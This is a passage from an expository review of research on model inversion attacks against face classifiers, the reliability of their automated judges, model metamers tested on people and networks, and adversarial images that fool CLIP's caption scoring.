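The first row shows how the evaluation classifier can inflate a modest success rate. Of 1,000 reconstructions, Gemini accepts about 284 and rejects 716. The evaluation classifier accepts 94.58% of the 284, or 268, and 90.09% of the 716, or 645, for a total of 913 or 914 counted successes. About 71% of these are faces that Gemini rejected. The total matches the reported 91.39% apart from rounding and a probable misprint. The study's table also gives a miss rate of 5.32%, which implies a true-positive rate of 94.68% rather than 94.58% and reproduces 91.39% exactly.

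In that row, the evaluation classifier is only 1.05 times as likely to accept a match as a non-match. In the PLG-MI row, it is slightly less likely to accept a match than a non-match. The classifier's acceptance is therefore almost useless for predicting whether Gemini recognises the right person.

In the PLG-MI row, only about 26% of the counted successes are false despite a false-positive rate of 99%, because Gemini accepts nearly three quarters of the reconstructions, which leaves few non-matches to miscount. In the artworks row, where the generator had learned from paintings and other portraits, nearly all of the counted successes are false. The evaluation classifier accepted almost three quarters of the results, but Gemini recognised the target in fewer than 2%. Part of that gap could arise because Gemini tends not to match a painted face with a photograph.

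The same pattern appeared with images other than faces and with attacks that were not white-box. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday objects and animals, the success rate fell from 66% under the evaluation classifier to 45% under Gemini. For an attack that used only the label chosen by the attacked network, the success rate fell from 80.94% to 72.91%.

### A defence that mainly affects the measurement

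If the evaluation classifier inflated every result equally, researchers could still use it to find which defence works best. Ho and colleagues ran PPA against a ResNet101 network with and without four published defences.

| Defence | Success, evaluation classifier | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| RoLSS | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| TTS | 42.52% | 18.44% |
| TL | 34.17% | 25.09% |
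| Negative label smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% |

RoLSS removes some of the network's skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, and TTS does the same in a second stage of training. TL (transfer learning) trains only the later layers on the private photographs. TL cuts the attack's success by 60% as measured by the evaluation classifier, more than RoLSS or TTS, but by only an eighth as measured by Gemini, the smallest reduction of the four defences.

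Ho and colleagues suggest that TL interferes with transfer. The early layers of the defended network keep what they learned from public images, while every layer of the evaluation classifier has adapted to the private ones. The two networks therefore rely on less similar features, so fewer false positives transfer between them. If they are right, most of the defence's apparent benefit came from reducing the error in the old measurement.

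Negative label smoothing ranked first under both judges. This defence makes a network overconfident, which weakens the gradients the attack follows. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the attack's loss and raised its step size tenfold. Against a ResNet-152 with this defence, the share of reconstructions that a standard evaluation classifier accepted rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

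Another measurement suggests that the harder search improved the reconstructions rather than just producing more false positives. Smith and colleagues also measured the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest private photograph in FaceNet's embedding space. The distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796, slightly below the 0.806 for an undefended network under the ordinary attack. Assessing a defence therefore requires a strong enough attack as well as a better judge.

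### Testing Gemini against people

Ho and colleagues chose Gemini after testing several models on ordinary FaceScrub photographs. It accepted 93.84% of same-person sets and 4.41% of different-person sets. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until the researchers removed the wording about identity, after which it did about as well as Gemini. Gemini's verdicts were also fairly stable. For PPA on ResNet18, three phrasings of the question gave an average success rate of 29.19% with a standard deviation of 3.21 points, and the newer Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08%. However, stable verdicts can still be consistently wrong, and ordinary photographs are easier to judge than images produced by model inversion.

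For a harder test, Ho and colleagues took 30 reconstructions from each of ten setups and showed all 300 to four people. They kept the 215 images on which at least three raters agreed. The raters split two against two on the other 85, so the test left out the images that people found hardest. This probably makes any judge look better than it would on all 300.

Ho and colleagues report that Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people accepted and 22.88% of those that people rejected. Nobody had optimised the images against Gemini, yet the second figure is much higher than its error rate on ordinary photographs of strangers, which was 4.41% for FaceScrub and 8.25% for CelebA.

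In another comparison from the same study, again with people as the reference, Gemini's false-positive rate is 15.13% and the evaluation classifier's is 43.70%. Gemini is clearly the better judge of the two, but Ho and colleagues don't explain why its error rate is 22.88% in one table and 15.13% in the other.

The percentages appear to come from different sets of images. Two of them fit a set of 215 images only if people accepted 62 and rejected 153, since 59 of 62 is 95.16% and 35 of 153 is 22.88%. The other two fit 18 and 52 out of 119. On this reading, Gemini accepted 94 of the 215 images (59 + 35) and people accepted 62, so using Gemini as the judge overstated the attacks' success by about half.

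The evaluation classifier's 43.70% is harder to explain. With Gemini as the reference, its false-positive rate is higher than this in 22 of the 27 setups, and above 50% in all but one of the 23 without a defence. A sample drawn from ordinary attacks should give a rate within the range of those 23 setups. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% margin of error for 119 images is about nine percentage points.

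Gemini's mistakes are also an unlikely explanation. It rejected only about 5% of the images that people accepted, so people also reject nearly everything it rejects. Leaving out the 85 disputed images may have removed the near misses that the classifier accepts most readily, but Ho and colleagues did not test this.

The size of the problem remains uncertain. The evaluation classifier accepts somewhat under half of the reconstructions that people judge to have failed, and often 70% or more of those that Gemini labels as failed. Both rates are far higher than the rate for photographs of unrelated people, which is under 1%.

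People do recognise many reconstructions, however. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) inverted models that process both images and text, and human annotators judged 53% to 61% of the reconstructions successful.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Anyone who knows how often a judge errs can adjust its count. Let p be the true share of matches, s the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The share q that it accepts in total is then

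q = p s + (1 − p) f

This is the sum that reproduced the 91.39% above. Solving it for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For PPA on ResNet18, Gemini accepted 28.37% of the images. With the rates from the human study, s = 95.16% and f = 22.88%, the true share of recognisable faces would be (28.37 − 22.88) / (95.16 − 22.88), or about 8%. The same attack scored 91% under the evaluation classifier.

This 8% is only an illustration, because Ho and colleagues pooled the error rates over ten setups and no one has measured them for this one. The result depends heavily on f:

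| Source of the false-positive rate | f | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| People, 215 reconstructions | 22.88% | 8% |
| People, the other comparison | 15.13% | 17% |
| Ordinary FaceScrub photographs | 4.41% | 27% |

The last row uses the matching true-positive rate for ordinary photographs, 93.84%. Even the first row is imprecise. If people rejected 153 images, sampling error alone would allow f to be anywhere from about 16% to 30%, and the corrected success rate to be anywhere from zero to 15%.

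A pooled rate can also be wrong for a particular setup. For the generator trained on artworks, Gemini accepted 1.56% of the reconstructions, and the formula with f = 22.88% gives −29%. A share can't be negative, so Gemini's false-positive rate there must be far lower than 22.88%. The formula also gives negative shares for three of the four defences. Because p rises with q, the correction would not change the ranking of the defences if Gemini's error rates were the same for all of them, but the negative results are a reason to doubt that they were.

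Even with the formula, the evaluation classifier can't give a reliable estimate of p. In the PPA row, s and f differ by only 4.5 points, so an error of one point in q would shift p by 22 points. With Gemini's rates from the human study, the same error would shift it by 1.4 points.

The correction may also explain why the classifier accepted Gemini's matches and non-matches almost equally often. If only 8% of the reconstructions truly match, about three quarters of those Gemini accepted are also failures. Both groups would then consist mostly of failures, and some of the classifier's apparent inability to tell them apart would be due to Gemini's errors.

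### Whether transfer proves adversarial features

Ho and colleagues conclude that many of the false positives contain Type I adversarial features, because the images meet the definition of a Type I example and transfer between classifiers far more often than ordinary photographs do. Meeting the definition adds little support, since the definition applies whatever the cause. The higher transfer rate is evidence for their conclusion, but it has other possible explanations.

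Partial likeness is one possible explanation for the disagreement between Gemini and the second classifier. A search guided by the attacked network may get a person's age, hair and face shape right but still produce a different person's face. Gemini would reject the match, while a classifier that must choose among 530 people might well pick the intended person as the closest match. Pairing photographs of strangers with identities at random doesn't test this explanation, because most of those pairs lack even a rough resemblance.

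Yuan and colleagues trained their generator on the public photographs that the attacked network scored highest for each private identity, and such photographs could serve as a fairer control. Most shared traits such as gender, hair colour and skin tone with the target, but they were easy to recognise as someone else. If the evaluation classifier gave these unaltered photographs the intended label nearly as often as it does the failed reconstructions, partial likeness would be enough to explain the transfer. Ho and colleagues did not include this comparison.

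Alternatively, the images may contain real information about the person that people and Gemini miss. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied features that help a network recognise new photographs but that people cannot see and small perturbations easily disrupt. Two classifiers trained on the same faces could both learn such features. A reconstruction containing them would then transfer to the second classifier because it resembles the person in a way that only the networks detect.

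Torp and colleagues' main experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. They trained networks to rely on these invisible features, and the share of reconstructions that a standard evaluation classifier accepted fell from 84% to 6.5%. If such features passed easily from the attacked network through the generator to the second classifier, that share should have stayed high. The generator was trained to produce ordinary faces and may be unable to reproduce most of these features.

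Smith and colleagues came closer to separating the explanations by scoring the same saved reconstructions with two evaluation classifiers. Both used the Inception design and learned the same identities from the same dataset, but one had also trained against small perturbations, which pushes a network towards features that people can see. On ordinary FaceScrub photographs their accuracies were 96.9% and 93.3%. Their verdicts on reconstructions were much further apart:

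| Attacked ResNet-152 (FaceScrub) | Accepted by the standard classifier | Accepted by the perturbation-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Mild training against perturbations | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Stronger training against perturbations | 43.0% | 90.1% |

For the ordinary network, the drop from 82.3% to 46.3% suggests that much of the acceptance depends on features that the perturbation-trained classifier doesn't use. These could be adversarial features or real features that people can't see. Partial likeness is a less likely explanation, since a rough resemblance in hair or face shape should survive the change of classifier. On CelebA, however, the share for the ordinary network rose slightly, from 45.9% to 51.8%.

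The other two rows show that the standard check can also understate an attack's success. Each classifier accepted more reconstructions from networks trained in its own way, even though the two classifiers shared their data, task and architecture. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier's judgments as the truth and report no human verdicts on the images. FaceNet's distances don't show which classifier is right either, because they placed reconstructions from the mildly trained network closer to the private photographs than those from the ordinary network, and those from the strongly trained network further away.

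A recogniser trained on entirely different photographs of the same people would be a better test. Features of the person should transfer to it, but quirks of the private photographs or of the first network mostly should not. An image that no viewer can identify is a false positive if the only privacy concern is that people might recognise the face, whatever made the image transfer. But if the image carries real information about the person, another face recogniser could still link it to them.

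## Model metamers tested on people and on other networks

Other models judged most of the recovered faces described so far, but perception research includes larger tests with people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested 270 people on optimised images and 120 on optimised sounds, and gave the same inputs to other networks. Their main searches used no face generator or other image prior, so the results show which properties an input needs to produce a given response in the network itself.

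### From colour matching to model metamers

In the study of perception, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that a person cannot tell apart. Colour is the classic example. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so two different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both.

A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same responses in a chosen layer of a neural network as a natural image or sound does. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the responses the same. Recognition requires some invariances, since a dog is still a dog in a different pose or light. If people share all of a network's invariances, they should recognise its metamers as the same kind of thing as the original.

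Feather and colleagues asked participants to name the object or word in each metamer, not to tell the metamer from its original. People notice many differences that have nothing to do with what an object is, and a network trained only to name objects may rightly ignore them. Naming is a more lenient test of the model, because anyone who cannot recognise a metamer at all could easily tell it from the original.

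### The search and its two success criteria

The search starts from random noise, so as not to favour any class. At each step it changes the input to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of the layer's responses to the natural image or sound and A′ the list of its responses to the current input. Each search ran for 24,000 steps, and the largest permitted step halved every 3,000. Nobody was trying to break into anything, but the network whose layer the search matches has the role of the attacked model.

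This match is stricter than those in the face attacks, which raised one cosine or one class probability, because every number in the layer has to agree. In these networks each layer depends only on the ones before it, so an input that matches at one layer also matches at all later layers, including the final answer. The earlier layers can still respond differently. Matching a late layer leaves plenty of room for such differences because it constrains relatively few numbers. One layer near the end of ResNet50 has 2,048, far fewer than the image has pixel values.

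The search never reaches a perfect match, so Feather and colleagues set two criteria for keeping a metamer.

- The responses had to match better than chance on three measures: two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. For each measure, the metamer's value had to fall outside the range found for a million random pairs of natural images or sounds.
- The network had to give the metamer the same label as the original. For networks trained without labels, the researchers added a simple classifier to supply one.

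The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²), where x and y are the responses to the original and to the metamer. If the search reduces its own error measure to 0.1, the squared error is 1% of the squared signal and the ratio is 20 decibels.

Matches only had to beat random pairs, but most were far better, with correlations close to 1. The remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise, so poor optimisation does not explain the results below.

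### Tests with pictures and spoken words

For the picture task, Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, boat and chair. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then visual noise for another 300, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original.

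The first experiment had 22 participants and used five standard image classifiers. The second had 21 participants and used five networks trained on larger datasets. People recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The attacked networks still recognised these metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's errors at these late layers had no consistent pattern, which suggests that they were guessing rather than seeing some other object.

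In the sound task, 20 participants heard two-second clips and typed the word spoken in the middle, choosing from 793 words, so a guess had about a 0.13% chance of being correct. Both speech networks produced the same decline, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

People learn to see mostly without labels, so Feather and colleagues tested whether training with labels caused the mismatch. They used four self-supervised networks, which are trained on unlabelled images to give two crops of one photograph similar embeddings. With 21 participants for three of these networks and 23 for the fourth, recognition of the metamers again approached chance at the final layers. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture, did not make the metamers more recognisable either.

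### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks for the same sense. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. If the metamers had exploited something all such networks share, the other networks should have recognised them. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has "idiosyncratic invariances", meaning it ignores changes that neither people nor other networks ignore.

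How well the other networks recognised the metamers, on average, also predicted how well people did. The rank correlations were 0.86 across 219 layers of image networks and 0.94 across 144 layers of sound networks. A panel of networks could therefore be used to screen metamers before a human experiment.

Layer depth alone probably accounts for part of these correlations. Almost any judge recognises an early-layer metamer, because it looks like the original, and almost none recognises a late-layer one from a standard network. This shared decline would produce a high correlation even if the judges agreed about nothing else. The correlations are also based on averages over many inputs and networks, so they do not show that a single other network can predict whether people will recognise a particular image.

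This result is the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found for model inversion, where a second classifier accepted most of the failed reconstructions. Shared training data alone cannot explain why those reconstructions transferred, because although both classifiers had learned from the same photographs, most of the image networks here also learned from one collection, ImageNet. The image prior may matter more, since a metamer made from noise, unlike a generated face, may contain nothing that another network can use.

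### Metamers that match several networks

If the mismatch comes from invariances specific to one network, matching several networks at once should remove much of it. In the four-pixel example, an image that reproduces the target's embeddings under both f and g must be the target, because the two encoders together determine all four pixels. Matching h as well as f would rule out no further images, because h discards the same information as f.

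Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers for groups of real networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search took ten steps towards matching one network in a group, then ten towards the next, and so on in rotation. One group contained four convolutional networks, and others contained transformers or networks trained to resist small perturbations. About 25 networks not used in the search then classified the resulting metamers.

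On average they recognised 42% of the late-layer metamers, with a spread of 24 points either way. The figure was below 20% in most earlier experiments. The convolutional groups did best, and their late-layer metamers also looked recognisable to Lukas and colleagues, unlike those from a single network.

One reason for caution is that "late" here means 80% of the way through a network, not the final layer, where Feather and colleagues found some of the worst results. Another is that recognition was only 48% for early layers, which ought to be the easiest, and 55% for middle ones. The new search may have weaknesses of its own, apart from the choice of networks.

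The transformers trained to resist perturbations gave the oddest result. Their metamers looked natural, almost like reconstructions of the photographs, but other networks often misclassified them. Other networks' classifications seem to be a poor guide here to what people would see. However, Lukas and colleagues ran no experiment with human participants and relied on other networks, image-quality measures and their own inspection.

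### Training against perturbations and smoothing the image

Training against small perturbations helped more than any other change Feather and colleagues made to the networks. During this training, a program keeps altering the training images slightly to mislead the network, which must still learn the correct label. In two experiments with 20 participants each, late-layer metamers from these networks were clearly more recognisable than those from ordinary networks. Random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit. Other networks also recognised metamers from the networks trained on misleading images more often, which suggests that the training had removed some of the idiosyncratic invariances.

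Sound networks also improved, though less consistently. Four of five networks trained against changes to the sound wave had significantly more recognisable metamers. Training against changes to the cochleagram, a representation of the sound modelled on the inner ear, worked better than training against changes to the wave.

Late-layer metamers remained harder for people to recognise than natural images and sounds in every network tested, including the improved ones. The picture task may make the improved networks' metamers seem more recognisable than they are, since with only 16 options people can often pick the right category from a badly distorted image.

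Feather and colleagues also tried changing the search for metamers rather than the network. Because many metamers look like static, they penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels and extreme pixel values. This made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet more recognisable, but training against perturbations helped more, and the penalised metamers were still far less recognisable than natural photographs. The penalties also made the target harder to match. At the strongest smoothness setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first layer met the success criteria, so the researchers used a weaker setting for that layer.

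A smoothness penalty also changes what the experiment measures. If people recognise a smoothed metamer, the penalty is part of the reason, because it keeps the search away from images that look like static. Those images would still match the target under the network. Face generators in model inversion have the same effect.

### Why robustness does not predict recognisability

Training against perturbations makes a network's metamers more recognisable. Across 26 image networks, more robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without such training. Among 25 networks that were all trained this way, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance.

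LowpassAlexNet, a modified version of AlexNet, blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns. VOneAlexNet, another modified version, starts with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. The two were equally robust to small perturbations, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly those from the middle layers.

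This is because the two tests concern different sets of images. A robust network gives the original's label to every image that people cannot tell from the original. For metamers to be recognisable, people must give the original's label to every image that produces the same activations as the original in the network's layer. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, it may label every harmless variation of a dog photograph as a dog, but also label static as a dog. In the terms used earlier, robustness protects against Type II examples, while an unrecognisable metamer is a Type I example.

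These results are compatible with those of Balasubramanian and colleagues, who found that training against perturbations left ResNet-50 more confident in images that looked nothing like the original. Their search steered each image towards a chosen picture of something else, whereas Feather and colleagues began with noise and did not push the image towards or away from any appearance. Such training can therefore make a typical metamer more recognisable and still leave the model vulnerable, or even more vulnerable than before, to misleading images found by deliberate search.

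Other common measures of network quality were no better at predicting recognisability. Accuracy on unusual images, such as silhouettes or photographs with added fog, had a correlation of about −0.17 with recognisability. Similarity to recorded brain responses had no significant correlation with it either.

### Whether people fail because the images are unfamiliar

People may fail to recognise a dog in a metamer that looks like coloured static because they rarely see such images, rather than because the network's representation is wrong.

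Participants first did 16 practice trials with ordinary photographs. They then did 12 trials that mixed photographs with metamers, and had to get seven of these 12 right to continue. During the main task they had to identify at least 15 of 16 plain icons, which excluded people who were not paying attention. The 12 mixed trials probably raised the recognition rate, since they removed people who did badly on such images. But they were too few to count as training, and nobody tested whether people could learn to recognise metamers over several weeks.

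The networks trained against perturbations provide better evidence. Some of their late-layer metamers also differed greatly from the original photographs, but people still recognised them. An unusual appearance is therefore not enough to prevent recognition. The content must also be missing or in a form people cannot use.

The objection has a stronger version. Developers train a classifier to tell dogs from boats, not to tell dogs from static, so its answer on static may reveal little about how it separates real objects. Testing this requires images in which people do see an object. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 of them with an image generator. They worked with four classifiers trained against perturbations, two at a time, and searched the generator's inputs for an image x that minimised

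L(x) = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class A, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to class B. A low value means that one classifier gives a high probability to, say, lion and the other to race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people for each image. The table shows how often different judges predicted an individual participant's choice.

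| Judge | Images | Agreement with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four attacked classifiers | Made to attack it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the same four | Made to attack other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other classifiers (average) | All | 67.3% |
| Another participant (average) | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other participants | Made to attack a given classifier | 85.0–86.8% |

People agreed with one another, so the images were not just noise to them. When participants said they were certain, their answers matched the majority answer of the other participants about 93% of the time, but matched the attacked classifiers' answers only about 50% of the time.

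The scores in the first row are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they appear. The two attacked classifiers always disagreed, and participants had to choose one of their two labels, so every answer agreed with exactly one of them and the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. A single classifier could still have scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier whose judgements matched people's would have scored about 86%, even on images made to attack it, and none of the four came close to that.

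The 17 other classifiers give a fairer estimate of the general gap between networks and people, because the images were not optimised against them. They had also been trained against perturbations, and they agreed with a participant 14 points less often than another participant did. The unfamiliarity of the images cannot easily explain this difference, since the participants saw the same odd images and mostly agreed about them. The rise from about 50% to between 65% and 72% when a classifier was not the one attacked also fits the idea that part of each network's error is specific to that network.

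This does not establish why people fail to recognise the static-like metamers, which are a different kind of image. Whatever the reason, the network labels such an image "dog" and people see no dog, so the optimised input does not look like its target to them.

Each person might also have idiosyncratic invariances. Nobody can measure every response in a living brain and search for an input that reproduces those responses, so the comparison is uneven because the search targets the network and never the viewer. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design reduced the networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. This suggests that networks can improve, but it isn't evidence that people have no such invariances. Comparing the participants with the 17 classifiers avoids the imbalance, because the search targeted neither group.

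### People in the search loop

Two studies from 2026 involve the viewer in generating the images. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, tracked the eyes of 45 people as they looked at photographs of scenes. After one to ten fixations (points where the gaze rests), the photograph disappeared. During a five-second pause, an image generator made a new scene from sharp detail where the person had looked and a blurred version of the rest. The person then saw either this scene or the original for a fifth of a second and said whether it was the same as before.

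Participants accepted 29.4% of the generated scenes as the original. They accepted 27.7% when the generator used random places instead of the viewer's own fixations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller test, ten other viewers accepted 8.4% of scenes generated from sharp detail alone and 45.8% of those generated from the blurred version alone, so most of the effect came from the general layout. Judging from memory after a brief glance also makes the scenes much easier to accept than an unhurried comparison of two pictures would.

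In that study, the viewers' gaze shaped the image, but they judged it only at the end. *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration; Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses participants' judgements to guide the search. The method starts from a photograph and changes it in a direction taken from a network's responses. The participant sees the original and the changed image in random order, then one of them again, and says which it was. The program makes the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one error. The size settles near the level that the person detects about 71% of the time.

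Eight people took part. The directions came from three layers of a ResNet50 trained to resist perturbations, with three statistical patterns per layer and two opposite changes to each pattern. Testing these at three distances from the centre of gaze gave 54 conditions, each tested 25 times. People overlooked larger changes in the patterns from the first layer than in those from the two later layers. The result held under four measures of image difference, so the layers' different scales don't fully explain it. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing does.

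Feather and colleagues found the opposite trend, with early layers close to human perception and late ones far from it, but the two experiments measure different errors. They looked for differences that people see but the network does not respond to. MAME changes the network's responses at every step, so it can reveal the reverse error, a large change that the network responds to but people don't notice. A layer can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. MAME also used texture-like statistics that discard position, and it measured whether two images looked alike, not whether people could name an object.

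MAME lets researchers search for human metamers without first finding a network that matches human perception, although the network still determines which directions the search explores. Because participants' answers steer the search, those participants are no longer independent judges of the image it produces.

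## Images without recognisable content that image encoders match to a target

A metamer had to reproduce a whole layer of a network's responses. A picture in an image search only has to score well against a caption, which is a much looser requirement. Two studies attacked encoders that people use for such searches. One looked for a single image that matches many captions. The other made nearly blank images that each match one chosen target.

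### How CLIP scores an image against a caption

Both studies attacked versions of CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for a text. It scales both embeddings to length 1 and uses the cosine between them as the score. To classify a photograph, a program embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a frog" for every possible class and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. To search a collection, it embeds the user's words and ranks the stored images by score.

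Radford and colleagues trained the two networks together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them online. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text. If a(i, j) is the cosine of image i with text j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(a(i, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(a(i, j) / τ) ]

The loss is low when the image's own text scores well above all the others. A second term compares each text with all the images in the same way. The temperature τ determines how much a small difference in cosine similarity affects the loss. CLIP's training adjusts τ, which ends at 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed.

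This loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own text and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767. At a temperature of 0.01, each wrong text counts e⁻²⁰ times as much as the right one, and the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.99993. The loss is then almost zero, so training does little to raise the 0.30 towards 1. In a real batch, some wrong texts fit the image nearly as well as its own, but the right text's cosine only needs to be a few hundredths higher than theirs.

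Scores in practice are correspondingly low. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, which they multiplied by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, built a public collection of captioned images and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The right threshold depends on the version of CLIP. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), keeping the highest-scoring 30% of one large pool requires a threshold of 0.281 with the ViT-B/32 version and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

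On ordinary pictures, the score is a good guide despite its narrow range. Hessel and colleagues found that it agreed with human ratings of captions better than earlier automatic measures which, unlike CLIP's score, needed human-written captions for comparison. When they paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time.

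### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. They called this the modality gap. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding was 0.82.

The gap accounts for only part of the low scores. The mean squared distance between matching embeddings is the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, plus the variation of the individual differences around their mean. If matching pairs average a cosine of 0.3, their mean squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. The gap contributes 0.82² = 0.67, a little under half. If the gap were the only difference, matching pairs would average a cosine of 0.66. The rest of the distance comes from differences that vary from pair to pair, perhaps because a caption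 leaves out much of what a picture shows.

Liang and colleagues traced the gap between image and text embeddings to two causes. The first is that an untrained network's outputs all fall in a narrow cone, and networks with different random weights have different cones, so the gap exists before training starts. The second is that training preserves the gap. When they moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other at a temperature of 0.01, the loss rose. When they trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75.

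The embeddings of two networks can separate even when both networks process images. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two networks the same starting weights and fed them altered versions of the same handwritten digits. At a low temperature, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. Mager and colleagues argue that two independent networks can lower the contrastive loss by moving their outputs apart, because this reduces the cosine similarities of mismatched pairs.

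Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, attribute the gap more to where the image and text embeddings start before training. They show that the loss comes close to zero once every image is nearer to its own text than to any other, even if a constant gap remains. Researchers disagree about whether training creates the gap or fails to remove it, but either would leave real photographs some distance from their captions.

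### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues set out to exploit this distance in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They reasoned that if photographs can reach only about 0.3, an image unlike any photograph might score higher, and with many captions at once. They named such images after "master prints", synthetic fingerprints that each match many people.

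Geometry shows why this is plausible. If two captions have an average cosine of c, the average of many caption embeddings has a length of √c, and an embedding of length 1 that points the same way has an average cosine of √c with the captions. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.51 between captions in the last layer of CLIP's text encoder. The value may differ in the space that texts share with images, but if c is 0.5 there, √c is 0.71. A single embedding in the middle of the text region would then score more than twice as high with a typical caption as a matching photograph does. Photographs don't have such embeddings, but a search might find an image that comes close.

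For a set of captions c₁ to cₙ, Freiberger and colleagues minimised

L(x) = −min s(x, cₖ), taken over all k

where s(x, cₖ) is CLIP's score for image x with caption cₖ. Each step therefore works on whichever caption currently scores lowest. Maximising the average instead could have produced an image that matches a few captions extremely well and the others badly.

The simplest of the three searches tried is a white-box search that starts from random pixels and takes 1,000 gradient steps. Its result still looks like noise.

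The black-box search uses the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn lists of 7,056 numbers into pictures. An evolutionary algorithm proposes about 31 lists at a time, CLIP scores the resulting pictures, and the algorithm shifts its next lists towards those whose pictures scored highest. The artwork test below took 18,000 rounds, or about 558,000 scored pictures. The result is an unrecognisable, grainy pattern.

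The remaining search is white-box and starts from an existing picture. It changes each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the result looks like the original with some visible artefacts. Limits of 10 or less worked poorly.

In the artwork test, the captions gave the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa*, *Guernica* and *The Starry Night*. Freiberger and colleagues chose well-known works because CLIP had probably seen them in training and would not confuse them.

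| Image | Captions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Each painting | Its own title | 0.27–0.33 |
| Each painting | The other nine titles | 0.03–0.20 |
| Random noise | All ten titles | 0.12–0.18 |
| Fooling image, from random pixels | All ten titles | 0.54–0.55 |
| Fooling image, from an existing picture | All ten titles | 0.45–0.49 |
| Fooling image, black-box search | All ten titles | 0.32–0.38 |

The two white-box images score much higher on every title than the painting with that title. The black-box image scores about 0.33 for most titles, only slightly higher than the paintings. On *Las Meninas*, it and the painting both score 0.33 to two decimal places.

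A larger test compared CLIP's scores for the fooling images with its scores for 1,250 photographs, 50 from each of 25 ImageNet classes. The image made from random pixels outscored all but one of the photographs on their own class names (99.92%). The image made from an existing picture outscored 99.76% of them, and the black-box image outscored 97.92%.

The images also outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs on the 975 classes not used in the search. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between those classes and the targeted ones. To support this, they optimised images for half the kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle or musical instrument in a dictionary, and the images usually scored nearly as well on the other half.

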